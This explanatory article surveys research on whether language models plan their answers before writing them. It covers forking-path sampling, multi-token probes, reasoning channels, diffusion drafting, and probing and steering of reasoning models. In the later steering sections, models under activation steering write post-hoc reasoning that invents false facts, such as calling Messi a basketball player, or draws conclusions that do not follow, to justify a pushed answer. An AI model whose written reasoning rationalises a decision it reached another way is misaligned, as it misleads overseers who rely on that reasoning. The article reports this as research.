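Two answers of the same length can have completely different conclusions, so a test of content has to compare those conclusions. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues did this for GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model now several generations old, in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024).

They first had the model write a base answer from its most likely tokens. At each position in that answer, they tried every token with a probability of at least 5%, had the model finish the text 30 times from each one, and recorded the final answers. This gives the probability of each final answer at every point in the text, and they used a statistical model to look for sudden shifts in these probabilities. The method uses about a million tokens per question, so they applied it to only 30 questions in each of seven tasks.

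One question required the model to identify an American actress born on June 19, 1972. The most likely final answer was the correct one, Robin Tunney, until the 34th token of the base answer, where the model wrote "Mia". After that, nearly every continuation ended with Mia Sara, who was born on June 19 of a different year. If the model had written "Robin" instead, most continuations would have ended with Robin Tunney.

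The base answer took the likeliest token at every step, yet it ended on a conclusion that was not the likeliest one at the start. The same happened with one of the maths problems. In both cases, most runs did not reach the base answer's conclusion, as they should have if the base answer were a stored draft that random draws only sometimes stray from.

At least one sudden shift appeared in 63% of the answers to a puzzle about joining the last letters of names, and in 27% to 43% of the answers to maths and knowledge questions. None appeared in a simple coin-flip task, where the model was generally sure of its answer throughout. Some shifts came at tokens that seemed to carry no content. In one maths problem, for example, the most likely answer depended on whether the model opened a bracket.

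Short stories had shifts in only 7% of cases, but this doesn't show that the model had settled its plots in advance. The prompt supplied two possible endings, and Bigelow and colleagues recorded only which one the model used, so everything between the opening and the ending could have changed without affecting the score.

Thirty samples per token give noisy estimates. *Forking Fast* (Bigelow, Zur and colleagues, 2026) repeated the analysis on two models with 8 billion parameters, using 200 samples at each step for 100 multiple-choice questions and 1,000 samples for two of those questions. The random fluctuations shrank with the square root of the number of samples, as expected from chance alone. The remaining variation was mostly smooth, with occasional sharp changes. So only a few tokens make a large difference to the conclusion.

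The conclusion can still be open during a smooth stretch. Suppose 60% of the continuations from some point end on A and 40% on B, and the split stays the same for the next fifty tokens. After those fifty tokens, the choice between A and B is still to be made. The model may well have both candidates available during that time, but it has not composed a text that leads to one of them.

Both studies score only the final answer, and an essay doesn't have one. But an essay has many places like the 34th token, where the model names a year, a person or a cause and the rest of the text has to fit that choice. Bigelow and colleagues give the example of "Billy woke up in a", which leads to one story if the next word is "hotel" and another if it is "spaceship". They suggest that a person who said "hole" when they meant "hotel" would go back to the story they had in mind, while a language model might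 go on to write about a hole.

### Reading several tokens at once

If the wording of an answer were already in the stored state, a suitable probe should be able to extract many tokens at once. Engineers have tried this to make models faster, using far more information than the single hidden state that Pal and colleagues read in *Future Lens*.

Samragh, Kundu and colleagues (2025), in *Your LLM Knows the Future*, appended eight placeholder tokens to the text and trained small additions to the open model Tulu3-8B to fill them in. The additions act only at the placeholders, so the model's ordinary predictions don't change. A small extra network picks the tokens one at a time, so that each fits the one before. The software then compares these guesses with what the model writes in ordinary decoding and keeps them up to the first mismatch. Each step yields the ordinary next token plus up to eight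 guesses, for a maximum of nine tokens.

| Benchmark | 1 placeholder | 4 placeholders | 8 placeholders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code (HumanEval) | 1.86 | 3.87 | 5.35 |
| Grade-school maths (GSM8K) | 1.84 | 3.75 | 5.22 |
| Chat (AlpacaEval) | 1.61 | 2.31 | 2.52 |
| Factual questions (PopQA) | 1.48 | 1.85 | 1.91 |
| Average of 13 benchmarks | 1.67 | 2.69 | 3.17 |

In chat, the method correctly predicts, on average, about one and a half tokens beyond the next one. Going from seven placeholders to eight raised that figure by only 0.03. An eighth guess counts only if the seven before it were right, so the model got all eight right in about 3% of steps in chat, compared with about 21% in code. Samragh and colleagues think code and maths score higher because they are more predictable. If so, the high scores are not evidence of a draft.

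The test favored finding a draft, because the placeholders pass through every layer of the model and can draw on the stored keys and values of the whole prompt. A draft made during prefill would therefore have been available at every step of the answer. The model could even have worked out the coming tokens at that step, without a stored draft. Low scores don't rule out a draft in a form that the additions couldn't use, or one that fixed the content but not the exact words. But a text ready to be copied should have yielded far more than two or three tokens at a time.

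Models without such training provide less evidence. Samragh and colleagues show that the original model ranks the correct later tokens among its top 200 candidates, but only for one question, "what is two plus two?", whose answer begins by repeating words from the question. *Efficient Training-Free Multi-Token Prediction via Embedding-Space Probing* (Goel, Gagrani and colleagues, 2026) fills the placeholders with an average of the prompt's tokens and leaves the model unchanged. This makes Llama 3.1 8B up to 26% faster, but the method is used to predict only one or two tokens beyond the next.

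Larger models do better at predicting several tokens ahead, and *On multi-token prediction for efficient LLM inference* (2025) offers an explanation that doesn't involve a draft. To predict the token after next, a model has to allow for every next token that the software might draw:

P(token after next) = Σ P(next token) × P(token after next, given that next token)

where the sum runs over all possible next tokens. Larger models concentrate their probability on fewer candidates, so there are fewer cases to average over. Later tokens become easier to read because fewer choices are open, and this can happen without the model having composed anything. A bigger model writing the essay might therefore be easier to read several tokens ahead in a stock phrase such as "at the turn of the century". When it reaches "The mill closed because", the cause may still be open, along with everything in the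 essay that depends on it.

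## Models that do draft before they answer

Two kinds of model can produce something like a draft before the user sees a finished answer. Reasoning models write a separate text first, and diffusion models roughly fill in a whole block of the answer and then revise it. Both do this with forward passes after prefill, so the draft takes compute to produce, like any other output.

### Reasoning in a separate channel

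The easiest reasoning models to inspect are open ones such as gpt-oss, a family that OpenAI released for anyone to download. These models write in a format called Harmony, which splits the output into messages and labels each with a channel. Reasoning goes into the "analysis" channel and the visible answer into the "final" channel. A third channel, "commentary", is mainly for calls to outside tools.

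In its guide to Harmony, OpenAI works through the question "What is 2 + 2?" The model first writes a label for the analysis channel and a note that this is simple arithmetic. It then ends that message, starts another in the final channel, writes "2 + 2 = 4." and produces a stop token. The software uses the channel labels to decide what to show the user. Of the 36 tokens in the output, 18 are reasoning, ten are formatting markers and labels, and eight are the visible answer.

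The same decoding loop produces a model's reasoning and its answer, so models have to learn in training which text belongs in which channel, and they don't always keep the two separate. Ronacher describes older models that, with reasoning switched off, wrote their reasoning into computer commands whose output is thrown away.

The model does this preparation before the visible answer, but the preparation is itself generated text. When a reasoning model starts its first reasoning token, it has only what prefill produced, just like a model that answers directly. If it then outlines the essay on the history of a town, every question about the essay also applies to the outline, including whether it existed before its first word. The software usually samples the reasoning at random too, so a second run might produce an outline with the strike at the mill instead of the fire.

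Once the model has written the outline, though, the outline's keys and values are available at every later position. A model that has written "founding, mill, fire, railway" can attend to that list as it starts each paragraph. If it has written the entire essay in the analysis channel, it has a full draft, and the visible essay may be little more than a copy. The readout premise would then be true of the visible text, but only because the model had already written the essay once.

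### Paying for text that nobody sees

OpenAI's developer guide, *Reasoning models*, says reasoning can take anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens. OpenAI doesn't release this text from the models it hosts, but it charges for it as output. OpenRouter, which sells access to many providers' models, describes the same way of charging in *Reasoning Tokens*.

In OpenAI's sample usage record, a request has 75 prompt tokens and 1,186 output tokens, of which 1,024 are reasoning. The other 162 are mostly the visible answer. If the user had asked for an answer half as long and the reasoning had stayed the same, the output would have shrunk by about 81 tokens, or 7%. Even a one-word answer would have shrunk it by no more than 14%. Asking for a shorter answer saves little on a request like this, because most of the output is reasoning the user never sees.

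If a request limits output tokens, the model may use them all on reasoning before it writes any visible answer, and OpenAI still charges the developer for them. OpenAI recommends that developers reserve at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output when they first try these models.

The saving is 7% only if the reasoning stays the same length. OpenAI says its models use fewer reasoning tokens on simpler tasks, so a request for one line on the town's history might shorten the reasoning as well as the answer. The saving could then be much larger.

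When a model reasons before it answers, the premise that most of the computing happens before the first word also depends on which word counts as the first. Suppose the prompt for an essay has 200 tokens, the reasoning 4,000 and the essay 1,000. About 4% of the computing then comes before the first reasoning token, but 81% comes before the first token the reader sees. At the 22 milliseconds per token in Modular's example, the reader would wait 88 seconds for the model to generate the 4,000 reasoning tokens.

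Some models start to answer before they finish reasoning. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 can write visible text before and between stretches of reasoning, and OpenAI suggests asking for a short opening remark when users need to see something quickly.

In an ordinary conversation, the model loses access to its draft after it replies. OpenAI tells developers to remove gpt-oss's reasoning from the conversation once the model has given its final answer, except where it is still working with tools. Suppose a user asks for one line about the town, and the model outlines a full history before writing that line. If the user then asks for the essay, the model can see the line but not the outline, so it has to write a new outline.

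### Outline, draft or deliberation

Users of OpenAI's hosted models see at most a summary of the reasoning. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* gives safety as the reason. An outsider therefore can't check whether GPT-5.5 wrote a complete essay, a list of topics or a few remarks about tone before the visible answer. Anyone who runs an open model such as gpt-oss can read its raw reasoning, but OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* advises developers not to show it to users, because it may contain harmful content or reveal the developer's instructions.

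OpenAI's own examples are too easy to need a draft, but they differ in whether the reasoning contains the answer. In the example about 2 + 2, the number 4 first appears in the visible answer. In the example about the capital of France, Paris appears at once in the summary of the reasoning, followed by deliberation about whether to add a hint of the city's charm and a decision to keep the reply direct.

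The number of reasoning tokens gives a rough check on whether a model drafted a long answer first. OpenAI reports this number even though it hides the reasoning itself. If a model writes 300 tokens of reasoning before a 1,000-token essay, the reasoning can't contain a full draft. If it writes 4,000, there is room for several drafts, but the model may have used those tokens to compare themes or check dates.

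Google DeepMind's *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026) reports that the ordinary open model Gemma 4 26B A4B wrote an average of 7,207 tokens per answer with reasoning switched on and 1,816 with it off, over seven benchmarks, mostly maths, science and code. These totals can't be split neatly into reasoning and visible answer, because a model without a reasoning channel tends to write its working in the answer.

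The closest benchmark to a writing task is IFEval, which tests whether a model follows exact instructions. DiffusionGemma, a diffusion model built from Gemma 4, averaged 1,464 tokens on it with reasoning and 239 without. If its visible answers were about equally long either way, it wrote roughly five tokens of reasoning for each visible one. That is more than enough for a full draft and some checking. But IFEval scores depend on getting every instruction right, which encourages more checking than most essays need. OpenAI lists drafting among the common uses for its "low" reasoning setting, which suggests that ordinary writing doesn't need a long hidden draft.

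Researchers have built experimental models that reason in hidden states instead of written tokens, but Sebastian Raschka, who keeps a public gallery of model designs, said that all the open models he was looking at still reason in tokens. Diffusion models, which also pass hidden information from one step to the next, are the more developed alternative.

### How a diffusion model writes

DiffusionGemma is an experimental model that Google released in 2026. It writes in blocks of 256 tokens, which its developers call canvases:

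1. Prefill runs as in an ordinary model.
2. The software fills a canvas with 256 tokens picked at random from the vocabulary.
3. One forward pass covers the whole canvas. Each position can draw on the stored prompt and on every other position, including later ones. The pass gives a probability for every possible token at every position.
4. The software draws a candidate token for each position. It keeps the candidates where the model is most certain and puts new random tokens everywhere else.
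5. The next pass takes in the new canvas, plus a weighted blend of the tokens the model considered at each position. A guess can therefore influence the next step even if the software didn't keep it.
6. The loop stops when the model is nearly certain across the canvas and its top choices are the same as in the previous step, or after 48 steps. The most likely token at each position becomes the text.
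7. If the answer continues, one more pass stores the keys and values of the finished block, and the software starts a new canvas.

To measure certainty at a position, the software uses entropy,

H = −Σ p log p

where p is the probability of a token and the sum runs over the vocabulary. Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability, and it rises as the model spreads its probability over more tokens. The software accepts positions from the lowest entropy upward, as long as the entropies of those already accepted add up to no more than 0.1. This matters because it draws all the candidates separately. If the model were torn between "mill" and "railway" at one position, and between "burned" and "opened" at the next, separate draws could produce "railway burned".

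In DiffusionGemma, a token can still change after the software has accepted it. In the older method, masked diffusion, a word is locked once the model has filled it in, according to Google's *Diffusion in Text Generation Explained*. For *Neither Parallel Nor Sequential*, Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026) recorded 600 answers from DiffusionGemma. In 380 of them, at least one position went back to random noise after the software had accepted a token there.

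Partway through the loop, DiffusionGemma has a rough version of a whole passage, which it can read and change before anyone sees it. This is much closer to a draft than anything researchers have found inside an ordinary model. But the canvas starts as noise, so the draft doesn't exist when prefill ends. The model builds it over about 12 steps on average.

### What takes shape first

In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (June 2026), Engels, McDougall and colleagues at Google DeepMind followed individual answers from one step to the next. In one example, they asked the model to explain photosynthesis in two sentences. After a single step, it predicted with nearly 100% probability that every position beyond 55 would be padding, the filler that follows the end of an answer, though its predictions for most of the words were still uncertain. The finished answer had 50 tokens.

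The padding predictions also give an estimate of the length at each step. If pᵢ is the probability that position i is padding, the expected length is

E(L) = Σ (1 − pᵢ)

where the sum runs over the canvas. When Engels and colleagues varied the number of sentences in the request, this estimate was close to the final length after the first step and almost exact two steps later. The request itself largely fixed the length, so a person could have made a fair guess too. Still, the model had marked out the space for its answer before it had most of the content.

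Another request shows the draft changing the answer. Engels and colleagues asked how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800, and told the model to state its answer first and then its reasoning. At step 3 the model was split between a one-digit and a two-digit answer, with 12 the likeliest of the two-digit ones. At step 4 it favoured 9. Over the next three steps it filled in the reasoning further along the canvas and changed the 9 to 8, with much higher confidence. (The eight squares run from 441 to 784. Counting 400 itself would give nine.)

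An ordinary model can't go back to its first word in this way. The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* compares Gemma 4 with DiffusionGemma on the problem 7 × (√(111 + 10) − 3) − 9², again with the answer first and with the reasoning channel off in both models. Gemma 4 answered −1, worked through the arithmetic, reached −25 and had to add a correction. DiffusionGemma also started from −1, but moved to −15 and then to −25 within five steps, so the user saw only the right answer. For this problem at least, Gemma 4 didn't have the correct result ready before its first word, though it could produce it a few lines later.

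These are single cases, and the correction sometimes fails. Engels and colleagues also saw the model settle on an early answer and its surrounding words before the reasoning was complete, which made the answer hard to change. They leave open how often the model corrects itself or settles early. Although DiffusionGemma can revise its answers, it scores lower than Gemma 4 on most of the benchmarks in the technical report. Its developers attribute this partly to a short training period and their choice to favour speed.

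DiffusionGemma also tends to settle the beginning of a text before the end, although nothing forces it to. Asaria and colleagues compared the order in which the software first accepted tokens with the order of those tokens on the page. They used a scale where 1 means strictly left to right and 0 means no relation. The averages for maths, code, factual questions and open-ended requests were between 0.43 and 0.60. The average was near zero only for structured data, where much of the layout is known in advance.

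DiffusionGemma drafts text in canvases of up to 256 tokens, and it works through the canvases from left to right, like an ordinary language model. It begins each canvas from noise and can't change a finished one. At 1,000 tokens, the town essay would take four canvases. If the mill burns down on the third, the model can't revise the first two to prepare for the fire.

### The cost of a canvas

If an answer takes K canvases and the model needs Nₖ steps for canvas k, the number of forward passes after prefill is

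N₁ + N₂ + … + N_K + (K − 1)

where the last part counts the passes that store finished canvases. Every step processes all 256 positions, whether they end up as words or padding. One step therefore takes about as much arithmetic as an ordinary model needs to write 256 tokens, and 12 steps take about 12 times as much for the same text.

For a single user, DiffusionGemma is still faster, because it uses arithmetic capacity that ordinary decoding leaves idle. A step on 256 positions takes 3.2 times as long as an ordinary step on one, and it yields about 20 finished tokens on average. In the technical report's test on one Nvidia H100 chip, DiffusionGemma generated 1,456 tokens per second, compared with 204 for Gemma 4. The advantage disappears at around 32 simultaneous users.

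With an ordinary model, each token cut from an answer saves a forward pass. Cutting a DiffusionGemma answer from 250 tokens to ten doesn't reduce the number of canvases, so it saves computation only if the shorter text needs fewer steps, which it often does. In the recordings by Asaria and colleagues, factual answers took 3.3 steps on average and open-ended ones 17.1. Multiplying by the average number of tokens accepted at each step gives answer lengths of roughly 19 and 215 tokens. An ordinary model would have used about 91% fewer decoding passes for the factual answers than for the open-ended ones, while DiffusionGemma used about 81% fewer. The factual answers may have needed fewer steps partly because the questions were easier.

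Shortening a longer answer removes whole canvases, so the saving is closer to proportional to the reduction in length. Cutting a 1,000-token essay to 250 tokens reduces it from four canvases to one.

DiffusionGemma can also write reasoning before its visible answer, in which case each request requires computation for both kinds of preparation. On IFEval it needed about 101 forward passes per request with reasoning and 24 without. If the visible answer takes about 24 passes either way, it accounts for less than a quarter of the passes in a request with reasoning.

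## Whether the conclusion is settled before the reasoning is written

Even without a draft, a model could have its conclusion ready before it writes its reasoning. If it is asked whether 391 is prime, for example, it could already have settled on yes or no, and the divisions it writes out would only explain that answer.

### Probing, forcing and steering

To find out when a conclusion forms, researchers probe for the final answer, force the model to answer early, or steer it towards a different answer.

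Goodfire trained probes on DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model with 671 billion parameters, to predict which of four options the model would finally choose. A linear probe on a single token's hidden state was right 32% of the time, averaged over all points in the reasoning, which is hardly better than guessing. A probe that combined the hidden states of all the tokens so far, and learned which ones to weight most, was right 88% of the time. The same kind of probe trained on random labels was right only 28% of the time, so the probe wasn't working out the answers by itself. The model evidently doesn't represent its likely answer in the same readable form at every token.

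To force an answer, the software cuts the reasoning off, adds the marker that ends it and the opening words of an answer, and lets the model complete them. Datta and colleagues did this after every sentence of the reasoning, which gives a series of answers A₀, A₁, …, Aₙ. A₀ is the answer with no reasoning at all and Aₙ is the answer after all of it. The last change comes right after step

t* = max { i : Aᵢ ≠ Aᵢ₊₁ }

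and if all the answers are the same, they set t* to −1. The method needs no training, but it records what the model answers when it has to, which may differ from what it would have concluded a few sentences later.

Steering works as in the experiments on rhyme, except that researchers push towards a different answer and count how many answers flip.

### Early on easy questions, late on hard ones

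Goodfire compared probes and forced answers with a third method, applied to the same reasoning. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text so far and predicted which option the reasoning would reach, or declined if the text gave no indication. If a probe can predict the final answer long before a reader can infer it from the text, the model that is writing the reasoning has information about its answer that it hasn't yet written down.

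On MMLU-Redux, a set of mostly recall-based exam questions in 57 subjects, probes and forced answers were highly accurate from the start of the reasoning, both for DeepSeek-R1 and for GPT-OSS 120B, OpenAI's larger open model. In 215 of 522 responses from DeepSeek-R1, the probe's confidence in one option started at 90% or higher and never fell below 90%. One question asked what "New World Order" had meant. The probe was over 90% confident before the reasoning began, but the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times.

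On GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, the probes and forced answers started much lower and improved gradually, at about the same rate as the text reader. Goodfire measured the mismatch between the probe's rate of improvement and the reader's, with zero meaning no mismatch. For DeepSeek-R1 it was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. The contrast was weaker for GPT-OSS, at 0.435 and 0.227. The probes may have worked less well on the harder set only because Goodfire trained them on MMLU-Redux, but the forced answers, which required no training, showed the same gradual rise.

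The same questions were harder for smaller models, and their answers became readable later in the reasoning. Goodfire repeated the MMLU-Redux test on models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1. In the smallest model, the probe's accuracy started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half.

Datta and colleagues found a similar pattern across four tasks. The table gives their results for Qwen3-4B, with GPT-OSS-20B at its high reasoning setting for comparison:

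| Task | Answer never changed, Qwen3-4B | Answer never changed, GPT-OSS-20B | Changes per question, Qwen3-4B | Reasoning after the last change, Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a tool | 98% | 87% | 0.2 | 41% |
| Multiple choice | 59% | 56% | 3.6 | 36% |
| Writing a search query | 54% | 75% | 0.9 | 65% |
| Maths with a numeric answer | 19% | 10% | 7.2 | 43% |

Models nearly always keep their first choice when picking from a fixed set of tools, but nearly always change their answer when solving a maths problem. On these problems, GPT-OSS-20B changed its answer 13 times on average. The paper's headline result, that Qwen3-4B changes its answer in only 32% of queries, is an average over these different tasks. It also appears to exclude brief changes that the model soon reverses, since the unsmoothed figures give a higher average.

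The last column seems to cover only questions on which the answer changed at least once. If it covered every question, the figure for tools would be close to 100%, because nearly all of that reasoning came after a choice that never changed. So even when a model revises its answer, much of its reasoning comes after the last revision. On three harder benchmarks, including GPQA-Diamond and a recent mathematics competition, the share of reasoning after the last revision was between 32% and 67%.

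Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, looked only at cases where the reasoning made a difference. They discarded every response in which the model was already right with no reasoning, and every one in which reasoning raised its confidence in the correct answer by less than 0.5. For the rest, they forced an answer after each sentence and recorded pᵢ, the probability of the likeliest answer after sentence i. They looked for the largest single rise,

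i* = the i with the largest pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁

and called that sentence the commitment boundary. Any series of numbers has a largest rise, so finding one proves nothing. But in GPT-OSS-20B the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest, and confidence afterwards stayed above the halfway point between its starting and final levels. The answer usually arrived in one sentence, and well after the start.

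The position of that sentence in the reasoning depended mainly on the model. It came after 13% to 23% of the reasoning tokens in Gemma 4 and after 43% to 68% in GPT-OSS-20B. Scalena and colleagues conclude that the model family matters more than task difficulty, while Goodfire stresses difficulty. The two findings are compatible because Scalena and colleagues had already removed the questions that the models could answer at once. Difficulty seems to determine whether a model needs its reasoning to reach the answer. If it does, the model family strongly influences how much text it writes after reaching it.

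For some problems, there is no way to know the answer early. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) tested tasks that require a chain of small steps, such as counting digits to tell whether a total is odd or even. The probability of the final answer stayed flat until one step before the reasoning ended, when all the digits had been counted. Some early signals appeared, but on almost all tasks they were less accurate than the models' direct answers.

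### Steering a decision before the reasoning

Two groups studied the moment just before the reasoning starts and tried to change the outcome by steering.

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, gave yes-or-no questions to five small models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families. The prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and they placed their probe at the colon. They scored it by AUC, the chance that it ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The probes scored at least 0.988 on spotting anachronisms and on judging social behaviour, 0.81 to 0.96 on whether a sentence about sports was plausible, and only 0.69 to 0.88 on logical deduction, which was also the task where written reasoning improved accuracy most.

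These probes detected more than the correct answer. The smallest Qwen model was right about anachronisms only 67% of the time, but the probe predicted its answers with a score of 0.988. A probe that tracked only the correct answer could not have scored nearly as high. The hidden state at the colon therefore contained information about what this model would say, including its mistakes.

Cox and colleagues then pushed the models' activations along the probe's direction, which flipped many answers. Pushes of equal size in random directions flipped fewer, though still a good number in the smaller models, where any strong push tends to make the answer random. The reasoning often changed to fit the new answer. In one case the model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player and used this to reach the answer the researchers were steering it towards. In other cases it stated only true facts and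 then drew a conclusion that did not follow from them. In a reasoning model, neither kind of push flipped many answers.

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied reasoning models' decisions to call a software tool or reply without one. In Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, a linear probe applied just before the first reasoning token predicted the decision with a score above 0.90 on both benchmarks, and above 0.95 in three of the four combinations of model and benchmark. The score dipped about 5% of the way into the reasoning and recovered by the end. The early prediction matched the one at the end of the reasoning more than 80% of the time.

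With the strongest steering, between 11% and 79% of decisions flipped, depending on the model, the benchmark and which way the model was steered. (The paper's summary gives 7% as the lower end.) Steering with a direction taken from an unrelated true-or-false task flipped none. In one example, the user asked the model to play the song "Baby Shark" when the only available tool set the volume. The model explained that it couldn't play music when it wasn't steered, but with steering it reasoned its way to setting the volume to 100.

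These experiments show that the directions affect the answer. But the push stayed on while the model wrote, as it did with OLMo's stories, so it may have changed the answer by changing the reasoning.

A comparison in Esakkiraja and colleagues' results suggests that this was part of the effect. With Qwen3-4B's reasoning switched off, the strongest steering towards a tool call flipped 29% of decisions on one benchmark, compared with 62% when the model reasoned first. Reasoning made the model easier to steer in all four such comparisons at that strength. It should not have done so if the decision had been final before the first reasoning token.

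It is also unsurprising that the choice of a tool can be read early, because the prompt contains both the request and the list of tools, and in some examples the list is empty.

### What an answer probe reads

A model that weighs several candidate answers in its written reasoning has to name them. Just before it writes "Paris", its hidden state must favour "Paris" as the next word, whether that is its conclusion or a suggestion it will reject in the next sentence. A probe for the final answer could pick up this preparation for the next word and make it look as if the model had already decided.

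Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, tested this with artificial puzzles in which a model follows rules to pick one of several names. Every candidate appears once in the prompt, in the same role, so nothing on the surface gives the answer away. They had Qwen3.5-4B write out its reasoning and measured how well a probe could identify the final answer at various distances from where the model's conclusion first named it:

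| Position of the probe | Final answer identified |
|---|---|
| 16 tokens before the answer | 18% |
| 4 tokens before | 39% |
| 1 token before | 86% |
| 2 tokens after | 39% |

Guessing scores about 18%, so the probe did no better than chance 16 tokens before the word. It did very well one token before the word, then got worse once the model had written it.

Next they looked at the token before the model first named a wrong candidate, in cases where it hadn't yet named the right one. They trained one probe to predict the name about to appear and another to predict the final answer. The first was right 97% of the time, compared with about 23% for guessing, and the second was right 22% of the time, compared with about 19%. Llama 3.1 8B gave similar results, at 87% and 24%.

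In another experiment, which they call exploratory, Han and colleagues replaced the hidden state before one candidate's name with the state from before another candidate's name. The model then wrote the other name 70% of the time, but its final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% when they left the state alone.

This doesn't explain all early readings, and Han and colleagues report a counterexample of their own. They ran Qwen3-8B with reasoning on questions from MMLU, the parent of Goodfire's question set, and used a probe that, like Goodfire's, could combine all earlier hidden states. At one layer, the probe beat a fixed guess by 63 percentage points when predicting the final answer, but by only 23 when predicting the next option mentioned. It beat the guess by 40 points on the final answer even before the reasoning had referred to any option by its letter. On the 102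 questions that the model got wrong, the probe predicted the model's wrong answer 80% of the time and the correct one 12% of the time.

The two experiments differ in the model, the task, the kind of probe and the positions probed. Han and colleagues tried to vary the model and the task separately, but their probes for the next mention didn't train properly on the puzzles, so they can't say which difference matters. It may be the difficulty of the task. Llama did no better than chance on the puzzles when it had to answer directly, and the probe detected no trace of Qwen3.5-4B's answer at the end of the prompt. Many MMLU questions, by contrast, only require a model to recall a fact.

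Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, also found a decision that forms late. Qwen3-8B followed a group conversation and had to decide at each point whether an assistant should speak up, for example to correct a mistake. Before the reasoning began, a probe that predicted the decision from the model's hidden states scored 0.664, where 0.5 is chance. A predictor that used only the text of the conversation scored 0.631, so the hidden states added almost nothing. After the reasoning, the probe scored 0.976.

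They also trained a version of the model to give its decision immediately, without reasoning. That version has to have its decision ready by the end of the prompt, and a probe there scored 0.997. The low score before the reasoning is therefore unlikely to mean that probes can't detect this kind of decision.

The score of 0.976 at the end of the reasoning shows that a probe can read the decision from the hidden states by then, but not that the decision was there before the model wrote it. By that point the model has often written what it should do, so the probe may only be detecting that text.

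Mendi and Bent also found that cutting reasoning short changes decisions partly by disrupting the format. Truncating the reasoning changed many decisions, but replacing the missing part with neutral filler of the same length changed even more. The disruption pushed the model towards speaking up almost every time, as it does without reasoning. The content of the reasoning had a modest effect of its own. So an early forced answer that differs from the final one may reflect the interruption rather than a conclusion that was still open. Goodfire saw signs of this too. In the 14- and 32-billion-parameter imitations of R1, forced answers became less accurate in the second half of the reasoning, but the probes did not.

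### A guess that turns out right

Even a perfect reading of a model's current answer wouldn't show whether the model is committed to it. Of the 100 odd numbers between 300 and 500, 33 are prime. Imagine a model that always guesses "not prime" first, then does the divisions and always ends on the correct answer. If it were forced to answer at the start, its answer would match its final one for 67 of the numbers, and a probe might also detect the early guess. But at that point the model hasn't tested anything. Its guess happens to be right for 391, but the divisions will overturn it for the 33 primes.

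The share of early answers that match the final ones partly measures how often the model's first guess is right. On easy questions it usually is, so good reasoning leaves it unchanged and the answer looks settled from the start. The first guess is often wrong on hard questions, and the reasoning has to correct it. This is why question difficulty accounts for most of the differences between the studies.

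Reasoning cannot improve a conclusion that was already fixed, so the gain in accuracy also sets a minimum on how often the conclusion changes. If a model answers a share a of questions correctly without reasoning and a share b with it, its answer must differ on at least b − a of them. For Gemma 2 9B on Cox and colleagues' logic task, reasoning raised accuracy from 65% to 90%, so the answer must have changed on at least about a quarter of the questions.

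A probe's high confidence doesn't show that the model has settled on an answer either. One of Goodfire's examples asks what a line of code prints in Python 3. DeepSeek-R1 leaned towards the option that would be right in Python 2, and after it had considered each option, the probe predicted that answer with 90% confidence. At the 38th step, the model's reasoning brought up the difference between the versions and the model switched to another answer, and the probe's prediction changed with it.

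A better test of commitment is to change the reasoning and see whether the conclusion changes. Cox and colleagues tried this on questions that the models had answered correctly. When they replaced the reasoning with three dots, at most 20% of answers changed in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. When they rewrote the reasoning to contain a mistake and imply the opposite answer, the models often gave that answer. On the anachronisms task, every model changed more than half of its answers, even though the probes could predict the original answers almost perfectly beforehand.

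By the definition used here, then, the models were not committed on that task. They had a strong first answer that they would keep unless the text contradicted it. A model would seldom write such a misleading argument itself, though. Its early answer may also shape its reasoning, as the invented claim about Messi suggests, so that in ordinary use the reasoning rarely contradicts the answer. The answer may then be settled for practical purposes, but it would still depend on the text, and an unlucky random draw in the reasoning could change it, as it did for the actress in Bigelow and colleagues' experiment.

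To test the reasoning on both sides of the boundary they had found, Scalena and colleagues altered numbers by up to five in GPT-OSS-20B's solutions to competition mathematics problems. When they altered 20% of the numbers before the boundary and made the model answer there, the answer stayed the same in 61% of cases. It stayed the same in 95% of cases when they instead altered 20% of the numbers after the boundary and kept the rest of the reasoning.

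The comparison is somewhat uneven, because in the second case the model could still look back at the intact calculation. And altering half of the numbers after the boundary changed 28% of the answers. The later text usually makes no difference because it usually agrees with the earlier text, but it can change the answer when it disagrees. The boundary therefore marks where the model has found its answer more than where the answer becomes fixed.

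### Stopping early

Software can end the reasoning early when the answer is unlikely to change, which avoids generating the remaining tokens. Forcing an answer after every sentence to check this would take too much compute, so researchers use probes, which need only the hidden states that the model already computes. When the probe's confidence is high enough, the software stops the reasoning and takes the answer.

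| Study and model | Questions | Reasoning saved | Accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goodfire, DeepSeek-R1 | MMLU-Redux | 68% | 97% of the original |
| Goodfire, DeepSeek-R1 | GPQA-Diamond | 50% | 97% of the original |
| Scalena and colleagues, GPT-OSS-20B | MATH-500 | 39% | 89% of the original |
| Scalena and colleagues, GPT-OSS-20B | MATH-500, more cautious | 26% | 98% of the original |
| Scalena and colleagues, GPT-OSS-20B | ZebraLogic | 6% | 86% correct, down from 97% |

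Goodfire's summary gives different savings, 80% on MMLU-Redux and 30% on GPQA-Diamond, and describes accuracy only as similar. With Qwen3-4B, Datta and colleagues could cut 500 tokens per question and lose less than 2% in accuracy. Cutting 1,000 tokens from the numeric problems lowered accuracy by about 4%. For tool choice, they saw no measurable loss wherever they stopped the reasoning.

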